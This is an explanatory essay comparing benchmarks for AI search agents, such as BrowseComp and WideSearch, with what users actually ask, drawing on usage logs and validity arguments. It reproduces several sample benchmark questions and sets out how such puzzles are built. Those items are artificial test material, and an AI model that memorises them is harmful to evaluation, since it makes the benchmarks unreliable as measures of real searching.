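# How Benchmarks for AI Search Agents Differ from What Users Ask

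## Search agents, and what a benchmark of them measures

A search agent is a language model that plans and runs several web searches for one request, reads the results and then answers. With a conventional search engine, the user has to choose the keywords, open most of the pages and piece together what they say. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek now all run searches during ordinary conversations, and OpenAI and Google also offer "deep research" products that return long reports with citations. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". For a search agent, the main tool is a search engine.

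Developers use benchmarks to compare search agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the hardest tasks are long puzzles that spell out every condition and whose answer is a single name or number. Users also ask questions that are vague, broad or have many parts, and they often want an explanation or a report. How much this difference matters is not obvious.

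### From request to answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example question "What are some good restaurants near me?" A model could answer from its training data, but the answer might well be out of date, so the first step is to call the search tool. Models vary in how often they do this. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 real prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

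Next the agent has to write a search query. The person's own words would make a poor one, because "near me" is useless to a search engine without the person's location. ChatGPT can estimate the city from the person's IP address and search for "top restaurants San Francisco" instead. If its memory feature is on and the person once mentioned being vegan, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

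The search engine returns a list of pages. The agent reads some of them and may then search again for something narrower, such as whether a particular restaurant takes bookings. Finally, it writes an answer with links. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of the field, divides this loop into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. Memory management means keeping what is useful from earlier rounds and dropping the rest. It hardly matters when looking for a restaurant, but becomes very important when the agent has read a hundred pages.

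Amani and colleagues also studied the loop in ordinary use, using 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from the four chat services. When an agent searched, the median number of searches per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek ran several searches at once, while Claude ran one at a time over more rounds. On every service, the searches grew more specific with each round, adding exact dates, places and names.

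### Need, query, search

People often conflate three things when they talk about "what users ask", and the restaurant example contains all three. The first is the information need, which is what the person wants to find out. They might want somewhere vegan, open tonight, and quiet because a parent is coming. The second is the query the person types, which is seven words long and mentions none of this. The third is the set of searches the agent issues, which may name a city and a diet that the person did not type.

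Librarians had worked out much of this before the web existed. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 2015; first published in 1968) distinguishes four levels of need: visceral, conscious, formalized and compromised. The visceral need is the real one, which the person may be unable to put into words. The compromised need is the question as the library's system receives it. A reference librarian interviews the reader to work back from the compromised need toward the visceral one, and asks about motives as well as subject matter.

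What people are looking for also changes as they search. The standard account of searching, as Hearst explains in *Models of the Information Seeking Process* (2009), assumes a fixed need and a query that the searcher refines until the right documents turn up, but observations of real searchers don't support it. In one study Hearst describes, researchers interviewed 15 business analysts and found that the results for one goal tended to lead to new goals, and that the main value of the search was what the analysts learned along the way. A fixed question with a fixed answer can't represent this kind of search.

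Evidence about one of the three levels is easy to mistake for evidence about another. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million searches that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service for researchers. In a labelled sample of sessions with two to ten searches, about 89% of sessions were fact-seeking. This does not show that people mostly want facts, because the log contains no user prompts, and an agent writing a long report on housing policy may look up one fact after another. Ning and colleagues note that even the first search in a session is often a rewording of something they cannot see.

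A log of typed prompts is incomplete in a different way, because it omits whatever the person wanted but didn't type. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of prompts had more than about 20 words, while almost all the agents' searches had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a traditional search engine use two to four. But even a long prompt can be an underspecified query, one that omits details needed to know what the person wants.

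### Deep search, breadth tasks and deep research

Deep search means finding one hard-to-locate fact through many steps of searching and reading. For example, part of a task in *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) is to identify the flight on which an airliner made an unusually high number of go-arounds, or abandoned landings, before landing safely. The difficulty is in finding that flight and ruling out all the others that nearly fit. BrowseComp, an influential browsing benchmark, is a test of deep search.

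In a breadth task, the person wants a complete set, list or table, and someone has to find and check every item. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who wants the minimum grades for a master's in civil engineering at each of the eight Ivy League universities and each of Australia's Group of Eight. No single entry need be especially hard to find, but the student needs all sixteen, and a table with only fourteen right could ruin one of the student's applications.

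Deep research means gathering evidence from many sources and combining it into a cited report, such as a survey of the open-weight language models that American companies have released. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this differs from deep search. A question writer can make a deep-search question harder just by adding another link to the chain. In deep research, the sub-questions have to serve a common goal, and somebody has to set a scope narrow enough that the task can be finished but broad enough that it doesn't become a checklist. Deep research also has no single right answer to check against.

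Wong and colleagues describe the three kinds of task from the user's point of view. Deep search is for "I can't find it", deep research is for "I can't write it well", and breadth tasks are for work a person could do if there weren't so much of it.

These labels are not settled. Java and colleagues define deep research as a lot of searching combined with hard reasoning, roughly anything that would take an ideal human expert more than ten minutes, whether or not it produces a long report. Listing all Oscar-winning films between 80 and 95 minutes long that adapt books by women therefore counts, while listing the papers at a particular conference does not. They add, rightly, that difficulty depends on what is already on the web. If somebody has posted the list of films, the task takes a single lookup. The more common sense of the term, which does require a long report, is still more useful for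 comparing tests with actual use, because someone who wants a list will judge the result by different standards from someone who wants a report.

A single request can fall into more than one of these categories. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for a table of all South Korean presidents that shows whether each one declared martial law. Listing the presidents is easy, but the agent must then research each one separately.

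### What a score stands for

A benchmark is a sample of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers has to adopt both as a shared standard, which is how a particular set of questions can come to be treated as a measure of a whole ability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and that how they are chosen affects what the score means. Its example is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers will have picked numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles large, awkward numbers.

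Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that people take it to measure. For search agents, that ability could be finding obscure facts or helping people find out what they want to know. The same score might be good evidence of the first but poor evidence of the second. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes the view that validity is a property of the test from the view that it is a property of the inference someone draws from the score. It develops the second view, which fits search agents better because it lets us doubt that a puzzle benchmark measures helpfulness without calling the benchmark itself invalid.

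Two narrower ideas, content validity and predictive validity, make the doubt testable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes content validity as whether a test covers the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure, and predictive validity as whether the score predicts performance in real deployment. Anyone can start to check content validity by comparing the test's questions with a list of real requests. Predictive validity is harder to check because it requires results from actual use, and the companies that run the services hold most of those results.

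Language-model benchmarks in general have similar problems. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 41% scored answers only by exact match with a reference answer, and just over half of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

### Where a test can part from use

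A benchmark can differ from use in its question, its answer or its score.

The question is often too specific. *When Search Agents Should Ask* and *VibeSearchBench*, two papers from the first half of 2026, both observe that existing tests of depth and of breadth generally assume a complete query; *VibeSearchBench* (2026) adds that the whole request usually comes in one turn, and *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) that ambiguity therefore goes untested. The developers behind *SearchArt* (2026) put a search agent online and invited people to bring it their daily questions. What came in often had unstated preferences and hidden assumptions, and many questions asked for comparisons on several counts at once. (This is a description, without counts, from people who wanted such queries as training data.)

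Benchmark authors have a decent reason for being specific. Wong and colleagues began with real user queries, found many of them ill-defined or ambiguous, and had annotators rewrite the promising ones until they were clear. Without that step, they would have had no agreed table to score against. A puzzle version of the restaurant request might ask for the vegan restaurant in San Francisco whose founder once played in a certain band and which moved in a certain year. That question has a right answer, but someone looking for a place to eat wouldn't ask it.

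The answers that benchmarks ask for can also be shorter than the ones users need. Short-answer questions, which accept a single name, number, date or phrase, are easy to mark, and *DailyReport* (2026) treats fixed-answer tasks as one of the two main groups of search-agent benchmarks, alongside those that call for reports. But someone choosing a restaurant wants a few options and some reasons, and a test that checks only a final name will miss any errors in the reasons. In the answers that Amani and colleagues studied, at least 15 to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the agent had cited or retrieved. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

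Even with a realistic question and a full-length answer, the score may reward something users do not value or ignore something they do. One task in *WideSearch* is to list every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, a table of 533 rows. Under the benchmark's strictest measure, a table with one missing or wrong entry gets the same failing score as an empty table. An archivist might agree with that rule, but most fans would be very happy with a list that missed one concert.

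Long answers pose a different problem because there is no reference phrase to match. Commonly, an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answer, scores them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that one task. Wang and colleagues, for example, break each of their tasks into about 105 yes-or-no checkpoints on average.

Such judges seem to agree with people more when the question is narrow. Amani and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on whether a given page supports a given claim. When rating an answer's accuracy, completeness and relevance on a five-point scale, the judge and the annotators came within one point of each other in only 67 to 77% of cases, even though that is a lenient standard for agreement. Java and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the claims in an answer and not its prose, although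 the prose also matters to readers.

None of this yet shows that the scores mislead anyone. Zhu and colleagues argue that questions written backward from a chosen answer stray from real needs, but they say only that better results on them "may not translate" into a better experience for users. People seldom read single letters in shrinking rows, yet an optician's chart measures something they need all day. An agent that can find one obscure flight has to reword failed searches, keep track of what it has ruled out, and reject a page that meets only four of five conditions. Those habits ought to help with restaurants and reports as well. Raji and colleagues, who are strong critics of benchmark culture, say outright that they do not deny the usefulness of benchmarks; they object to the sweeping claims people base on them.

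Odd-looking questions alone don't show that the mismatch between benchmarks and what users ask matters. It matters if agents that lead on fully specified puzzles fall behind when the details are removed, if training on short answers doesn't improve reports, or if users prefer the systems that score lower. It matters less if the ranking of the systems stays the same across these comparisons. A puzzle score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of users will be satisfied, but it could still identify the better of two agents, which is all that many buyers and developers want from it.

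## How short-answer deep-search questions are written

Most well-known tests of deep search use short-answer questions. Their writers usually produce these by answer-first construction, which means choosing the answer and then describing it indirectly. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) explains this method in unusual detail and uses it to build a Chinese-language test of 289 questions.

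### Writing a question backward

The writer starts by choosing an answer. Suppose it is Smeaton's Tower, a lighthouse in the English port of Plymouth. Zhou and colleagues want an answer that anyone can check against reliable sources without interpretation, and that is too specific to be common knowledge.

Next the writer collects facts about the lighthouse. The engineer John Smeaton built it on the Eddystone rocks, out at sea, and first lit it in 1759. He modelled its shape on an oak tree. In the 1870s engineers found that the sea was wearing away the rock underneath, though the tower was sound. Workers later rebuilt the upper part in Plymouth and left the base on the rock, where it still stands.

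Then the writer makes these facts vague. The year becomes a quarter of a century, the oak becomes "a living thing", and the word "lighthouse" disappears. No single clue should give the answer away, so the writer keeps combining clues until only one thing fits all of them. Plenty of old buildings have moved, but few left their base behind. The finished question might read:

> A structure from the third quarter of the eighteenth century was moved because the ground beneath it was eroding. Most of it now stands in a port some miles away, but its base remains at the original site. Its designer modeled its shape on a living thing. What is the structure called today?

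Finally, the writer checks that a quick search doesn't find the answer. Zhou and colleagues' annotators tried three keyword combinations on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. They also gave the questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search on, and rewrote those that both models answered easily. The lighthouse question might well not pass this check, in which case the writer could add another link to the chain and ask, say, where the designer of the replacement lighthouse was born.

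A person interested in the same lighthouse might type something like this:

> we've got saturday in plymouth with two kids, is the lighthouse worth it or is there something better if it rains

Someone asking about a particular building already knows which one they mean and wants to learn about it, whereas the puzzle gives details about the building and leaves out its name. When a parent asks where to take their children, no single phrase could be the right answer, because a good reply depends on opening hours, the forecast and the children's ages, which the parent hasn't mentioned.

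A writer who works backward from an answer knows that it fits the question but can't easily know that no other answer does. Zhou and colleagues began with 480 draft questions. Annotators tried to solve one another's questions within ten minutes using only search engines, and the team removed 76 that were too easy. The team then ran several strong AI agents on the remaining 404 and checked by hand whether any different answer the agents gave also met every condition. They discarded 115 questions as ambiguous, more than a quarter of the 404.

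*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), a harder test in 13 languages, deals with this problem by adding "fingerprints", which are conditions that determine which candidate is right without helping anyone find it. The paper's example is that a book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats.

### BrowseComp and its relatives

Most of these tests are modelled on BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a later version with a fixed set of documents, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe the original as 1,266 fact-seeking questions, deliberately hard for both people and language models, with concise answers that are easy to check. In their sample question, the solver has to identify a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once had help from selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television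 show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to split the questions into self-contained parts, about seven per question.

An LLM judge is instructed to compare the agent's final answer with the reference answer and not to attempt the problem itself. An agent can therefore guess, or give a muddled explanation, and still get full marks if its final answer matches the reference.

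For the Chinese version, Zhou and colleagues wrote new questions because translated ones could often be answered by simple keyword matching. In one, the system has to name a television drama given the year its second female lead entered show business, the home town of its female lead's husband, and when its male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala. OpenAI's Deep Research did best of the more than 20 systems tested in April 2025, answering 42.9% of the questions correctly, and many systems scored below 10%.

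*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark with a different aim, tests general assistants on 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take several steps and tools. People answered 92% of them, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agent scored 64.8% on the public questions. One of the easier questions, reproduced in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), is how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his record marathon pace. People are unlikely to need this answer, but the question names the runner, the source for the distance and the rounding to use, so the agent doesn't have to work out what it is about.

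xbench-DeepSearch comes from a family of tests that Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *xbench*, designed around professional work. Zhu and colleagues class GAIA's tasks as starting from a question, xbench-DeepSearch's as partly so, and BrowseComp's as starting from the answer. All three mostly want one item back.

The xbench recruitment tasks suggest that answer-first questions need not sound artificial. For one type of task, an annotator starts with a real person and adds conditions until only that person fits. The result resembles what a client might send a headhunter when the client has a list of requirements but no name. Someone who remembers a film's plot but not its title is in a similar position. In both cases the clues come from what the person needs or remembers, whereas the clues about the lighthouse are there only to make it hard to find.

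### Why designers want one short answer

Aji and colleagues argue that a single short answer is easier to grade, leaves graders less to disagree about, and makes the difficulty come from finding the answer rather than interpreting it. When they tried different judge models, the overall scores changed by at most 0.80 percentage points. Ratings of full-length answers are much less consistent, as Amani and colleagues showed by comparing judges with human annotators. Short answers also let a developer compare twenty versions of an agent overnight, without experts reading reports.

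Writers can also make the questions harder at will. Aji's group met regularly to discuss what current models got wrong, and a second annotator could send a question back for being too easy. The group also tested seven models on the questions without internet access and dropped 77 whose answers the models already seemed to know, which left 423.

One of the surviving questions, written in German, begins with a video in which a YouTuber tours the new map of a truck-driving game and points out a wrongly drawn pavement. The agent must find the video, identify the real street, notice the bank a few metres back, and use the bank's 2010 remuneration report to find which of its continuing businesses had the second-highest operating profit. It seems unlikely that any user would want to know this. Aji and colleagues concede that their test "does not always represent the natural distribution of everyday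 search queries".

When writers keep adjusting questions until current models fail, they may be measuring those models' quirks. In a sample of 30 questions, people without AI help solved 15 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, but only eight of these were the same questions. People found the Indonesian questions fairly quick, while the model did badly on them. How hard a question is for a model is therefore a poor guide to how much work an agent would save someone.

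### Whether forward searching can solve them

Zhu and colleagues object that backward-written questions stray from real needs and that some may be impossible to solve by a natural forward search. It takes one lookup to get from Smeaton's Tower to the oak tree, but a searcher starting from "a living thing" might have to consider thousands of structures to find the tower, because nobody indexes buildings by what inspired their shape. The writer never has to do that search. In BrowseComp-ZH, a question passed the difficulty check if its logic was coherent and a colleague failed to answer it in ten minutes, so it could pass without anyone having solved it from the question alone.

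Few BrowseComp questions seem to be truly impossible. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a trial in which people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, with a minimum of two hours' searching before they could give up. The best agents now answer more than 90%, so less than a tenth can be out of reach, although an agent doesn't have to search for an answer it already knows.

The main argument for answer-first puzzles is that they test persistence separately from other skills. Zhou and colleagues point out that a simple keyword search can answer many questions in older tests such as HotpotQA, so those tests are a poor measure of whether an agent can plan a long search. Answer-first puzzles are meant to require that kind of search.

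Chen and colleagues have the best evidence that BrowseComp isolates searching in this way. They gave GPT-4.1 all the documents that supported each answer, and it got 93.5% of the questions right. When it had to find the documents itself with a basic keyword search tool, it got 14.6%. Almost all of the difficulty is therefore in finding the documents, and the score depends very little on working out what a person meant or deciding what is worth telling them.

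### Fixing the document collection

On the live web, a score depends on the search engine as well as the agent. Aji and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 31.7% to 19.2% when each used its maker's search tool. When both used Exa, an outside search service, GPT-5.6 Sol won by 26.7% to 22.2%. The web also changes from month to month, so a laboratory can't repeat an old test exactly.

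BrowseComp-Plus removes both problems by having every agent search the same 100,195 documents. To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. After this process, 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. The team also added decoys, which are pages that Google returned for parts of the questions but that don't support the answer. The average question has about six supporting documents and 76 decoys.

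Because the documents were fixed, the experimenters could change only the search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning. With the same change, Claude Opus 4 went from 15.5% to 36.1%. Both agents also made slightly fewer searches with the better tool. Some of an agent's apparent skill on a live test may therefore come from the search engine it uses. A fixed collection also lets researchers measure evidence recall, the share of the supporting documents that an agent retrieved.

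This control makes the test somewhat less realistic. *CAFE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a training method, notes that BrowseComp's live search is closer to real browsing. The 830 questions aren't a random sample of BrowseComp, because Chen and colleagues dropped 42 that depended on distances in Google Maps, along with many for which o3 or the students couldn't assemble the evidence. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on a much larger, separately built set of 553 million web documents, using only the BrowseComp-Plus questions that those documents can answer.

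Chen and colleagues argue for fairness and repeatability, and don't claim that the questions are typical of what people ask. Their original subtitle described BrowseComp-Plus as a benchmark for a "deep-research agent". In the conference version, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed this to "deep search agents", which better describes what the questions test.

### Searching, or confirming a guess

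An agent can answer a BrowseComp question by recognising the answer from its training data and searching the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* investigates how often this happens.

The simplest check was to test models without search tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and Kimi K2.6 reached 62% on the Chinese version. Requiring only one success in four attempts is generous, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses, but a model without search should score close to zero on a test of searching.

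The experimenters then restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Across six models, the average score fell from 26.1% with no tools to 6.2% with tools that could find only irrelevant pages and decoys. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar drop in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% on their Chinese test without web access and 7.6% with it.

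*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the fall as a sign that agents use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. It argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when searching turns up nothing useful. I'm not sure users would agree. An agent is being careful when it abandons a hunch that a long search didn't support, and someone asking about a medicine or a contract might want that care.

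In a third experiment, the experimenters traced where the key information in each search first appeared. For every model, more than half of the searches came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. This is not necessarily a flaw, since good human searchers also guess and test. But when the agents retrieved a supporting document, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

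*LiveBrowseComp* then offers a benchmark of 335 questions on which memory is little help. Each question has at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The writers drew on databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out events that had received wide coverage. Three people tried each question, and the team rejected a question if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

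Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their individual scores on BrowseComp (51.4% to 77.3%). The new questions don't seem inherently harder, because people solved 31% of them, almost the same share as on BrowseComp.

The paper's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, and between BrowseComp and its Chinese version it is 0.87. DeepSeek v3.2 rises from last place to sixth, and GLM 5.1 falls from fourth to seventh, but Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 take the top three places on both tests. A buyer who chose any of these three by its BrowseComp score would still have chosen well, but would have badly overestimated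 how often it could find something new.

How much this matters to users depends on what they ask. For a question about an old film, an agent can do its job by remembering the title and then confirming it. Memory is much less useful for questions about last week's match or a newly disclosed software flaw.

### What a nearly solved test can still show

Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard of the BrowseComp scores that laboratories report. These were the highest as of October 2026:

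| System | BrowseComp score | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | 92.2% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | July 2026 |

A system that scores 92% on BrowseComp misses only about 100 of the 1,266 questions, and some of the benchmark's reference answers are faulty. While building BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found that the writer of a question about an author who later returned to acting had confused two people with the same name. They removed 13 other questions as ambiguous, including one that asks for the username behind an online story credited to three usernames.

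Gaps of about a point at the top therefore mean very little, especially because how a laboratory runs the test can make a larger difference. Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and five points higher as a team. Google reported 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the same model scored 67.0% in *LiveBrowseComp*, which ran every model in the same plain setup, without summarising or trimming what the agent had already read.

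BrowseComp is still useful for comparing how much computation models need. In September 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported a score of 84.0% for AREX-2, a model with 27 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. That is slightly higher than the April score of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's flagship models. Claude Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6, using about a fifth as many tokens. Users would notice savings like these in the price and the waiting time, even if they never asked a question like the ones in BrowseComp.

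An agent that finds 40% of the answers when others find 90% probably gives up too early or loses track of what it has read, and either fault would also hurt it on ordinary requests. Even a high score doesn't show that deep search is solved. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 90.4% on BrowseComp but only 19% to 27% on *HyperBrowseComp*, where nearly two-thirds of the questions depend on something other than plain text, such as a video, a scanned page or a map.

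## What logs show about the questions people ask

The parent planning a Saturday in Plymouth and the lighthouse puzzle are both invented examples, so comparing them doesn't show how often people ask either kind of question. Usage logs, the records of requests sent to a working system, are better evidence. Companies keep most of their logs private, but Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, used its own to write a benchmark called DRACO.

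About a fifth of the requests in one published log are for a fact, compared with almost nine-tenths in another. Most of this difference disappears once we separate what people type from what agents search for.

### Prompts from the public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful sample of what the general public asks a chatbot with web search. The team added a search tab to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. Visitors typed a prompt, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 people in 136 countries.

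About 58% of the prompts were in English, 12% in Russian and 7% in Chinese. In 22.4% of the conversations, the visitor wrote more than once, usually to clarify the request or follow up on it. BrowseComp and SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, are entirely in English and allow only one turn.

To classify the prompts, three of the researchers read 100 of them, described in their own words what each person wanted, and merged their descriptions into nine intents. GPT-4.1 then labelled the whole collection for about $20. These are the intents, with examples from the paper's own definitions:

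| Intent | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lookup | Who invented lambda calculus? |
| Information synthesis | Summarize the main events of the French Revolution |
| Analysis | Analyze the pros and cons of nuclear energy |
| Recommendation | Best laptop for machine learning under $1500 |
| Explanation | What led to the fall of the Roman Empire? |
| Guidance | How do I renew my passport online? |
| Creative generation | Write a short fantasy story set on Mars |
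| Text processing | Translate this paragraph from Spanish to English |
| Other | pizza. |

Factual lookup made up 19.3% of the prompts. Most of the rest called for something a short-answer question can't test, such as weighing options or giving instructions. Some had little to do with searching, even though the visitors had chosen a search tab.

The 19.3% counts prompts by their single main intent, and a different team could easily have arrived at a figure several points away, because annotators sometimes disagree about which intent is the main one. Miroyan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels on 150 prompts and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.812. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. That comparison allowed a second label, because a prompt can have two purposes. Under the same rule, the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.79, but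 when each had to pick a single main intent, their agreement fell to 0.65.

User prompts averaged 57.1 words, compared with 16.3 for SimpleQA questions and 103.3 for BrowseComp questions. Lookups averaged about 17 words, close to SimpleQA's average, while all other prompts averaged about 67. Prompts that asked the model to process a text were the longest, averaging 85 words, presumably because people had pasted the text in. Long user prompts therefore often contain material to work on, whereas BrowseComp questions are long because of their clues.

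### How the prompts compare with the tests

Miroyan and colleagues also looked for differences between the prompts and the benchmark questions without deciding in advance what those would be. GPT-4.1 read samples of both and proposed ways in which they differed. Another model cut the proposals down to five, and a third checked how many of 100 examples from each collection fitted each description. These are some of the largest differences from BrowseComp:

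| Description | Search Arena | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Framed as a puzzle or an investigation | 3% | 80% |
| Sets explicit limits of time or place | 25% | 99% |
| Needs detailed clues from several sources combined | 36% | 92% |
| Brief, with little context | 80% | 23% |
| About a well-known topic, product or service | 75% | 48% |
| Wants practical advice or instructions | 29% | 1% |

The checking model must have classified questions loosely, because it counted 23% of BrowseComp's questions as brief although they average more than a hundred words. But an error of that size couldn't explain a gap between 3% and 80%, so it remains true that people almost never give search agents puzzles to solve.

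The comparison with SimpleQA gives less support to the claim that four-fifths of use lies outside the tests. By this method, 41% of the Search Arena prompts asked for exact details such as names, dates or numbers, and 43% called for a single answer that someone could verify. With samples of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between 43% and 19.3%. More likely, the two methods measure different things. For example, a labeller might choose "analysis" for a question about which of two phones has the longer battery life, because it asks for a comparison, but the question still has one right answer.

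A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and two-fifths of these prompts had a short, checkable answer. A benchmark of short factual questions is relevant to this large minority. BrowseComp is a worse match because its questions are much more constrained than a typical lookup.

About half of SimpleQA's questions concern obscure topics, compared with 7% of the prompts, and only 7% ask for recent or live information, compared with 35% of the prompts. The difference in freshness matters because, as *LiveBrowseComp* found, agents do much worse when they can't rely on what they remember.

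### What researchers ask

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) released a log of 258,935 queries that consenting users sent between February and August 2025 to two tools run by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA writes a report with citations. Both are part of a service called Asta. The log lets us check whether scientists write longer, more precise requests than the general public, as one might expect.

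GPT-4.1 labelled a random 30,000 of the queries, and could give each one several intents:

| Intent | PaperFinder | ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|
| Explore a broad topic | 65.0% | 51.6% |
| Define or explain a concept | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| Find causes or relationships | 12.0% | 19.1% |
| Get guidance on methods | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Find a specific fact | 2.8% | 12.6% |
| Compare things | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| Find a particular paper | 4.1% | 0.7% |

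Most of these requests are broad, and many are very short. The most common style on both tools is a string of keywords, such as "piracetam efficacy" or "GLP-1 and diabetes". One PaperFinder user typed just "Enzymatic electrolysis". Fewer than half of the queries state any constraint on what the tool should return. The most common constraint, on the method a study used, appears in 42% of them, and only 5% limit the dates.

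Real use is often simpler than the tests, as well as broader, which complicates the idea that benchmarks are too easy compared with the messy requests of real life. "GLP-1 and diabetes" is about the simplest search an agent can run, and any search engine will return many relevant papers. The hard part is deciding which of thousands of papers the user would want, and what to tell someone who might be a medical student or might run a clinical trial. A BrowseComp question, by contrast, defines the target exactly but makes it very hard to find.

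The share of queries that contain constraints depends heavily on how constraints are counted. People can disagree, for example, about whether "mouse models of obesity" restricts the method or just names the topic. Haddad and colleagues also analysed queries to Semantic Scholar, the conventional academic search engine on which Asta is built. Under their labels for search criteria, 29% of those queries constrained the method. A separate analysis, in which a model broke each query into its parts, found a constraint of any kind in only 10% of the engine's 2025 queries.

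ScholarQA queries averaged 37 words and PaperFinder queries 17, compared with five on Semantic Scholar, though a small number of very long queries raise the averages. Some users pasted whole paragraphs from their drafts and asked a question about them. Others treated the tools as general assistants, including one who asked ScholarQA to write a PhD proposal that would evade Turnitin's detection software.

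A few queries do resemble deep search. One person was trying to identify a paper they remembered, which used the language model BERT and made a certain point about ranked results. This is a real version of an answer-first puzzle. Such queries can't be common, because requests for a particular paper made up only 4.1% of PaperFinder's queries, and that includes queries where people just pasted a link.

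People also worked out what they wanted while searching. About 19% of ScholarQA's users and 15% of PaperFinder's submitted nearly the same query again, typically within about 15 minutes. They usually added a small requirement, such as a format or a preferred language, which they seem to have noticed only when they saw a result that didn't meet it. The goals of the business analysts in Hearst's account similarly changed as they read.

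The same people asked more specific questions as they gained experience. Broad exploration fell from 61% of first queries to 53% of queries after a person's tenth, while requests for evidence to support a claim rose from 6% to 10%. But keyword queries remained common even among experienced users, so inexperience alone doesn't explain them.

### Why written examples come out too complete

Evidence from online shopping suggests that the short, vague queries people type are harder for benchmark writers to imitate than they might expect. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compares one month of queries from a marketplace's live search box with queries that people wrote for a study and queries that a language model generated.

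The live queries averaged 4.8 words, with a median of three. The queries that people in the study wrote in response to a description of a shopper or a picture of the website averaged 14.3 words, and the model's averaged 17.6. Nearly half of the live queries had one or two words, compared with 0.4% of the queries written for the study.

The human participants in the shopping study were given a description of a shopper and imagined a realistic need, but their queries were about three times as long as real ones. It is natural to put such a description into the query. People write more to a chatbot than to a shopping search box, but annotators who write "realistic" requests for a search-agent benchmark are in much the same position as the participants, and are likely to include details that a real user would leave out.

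### Searches that agents send

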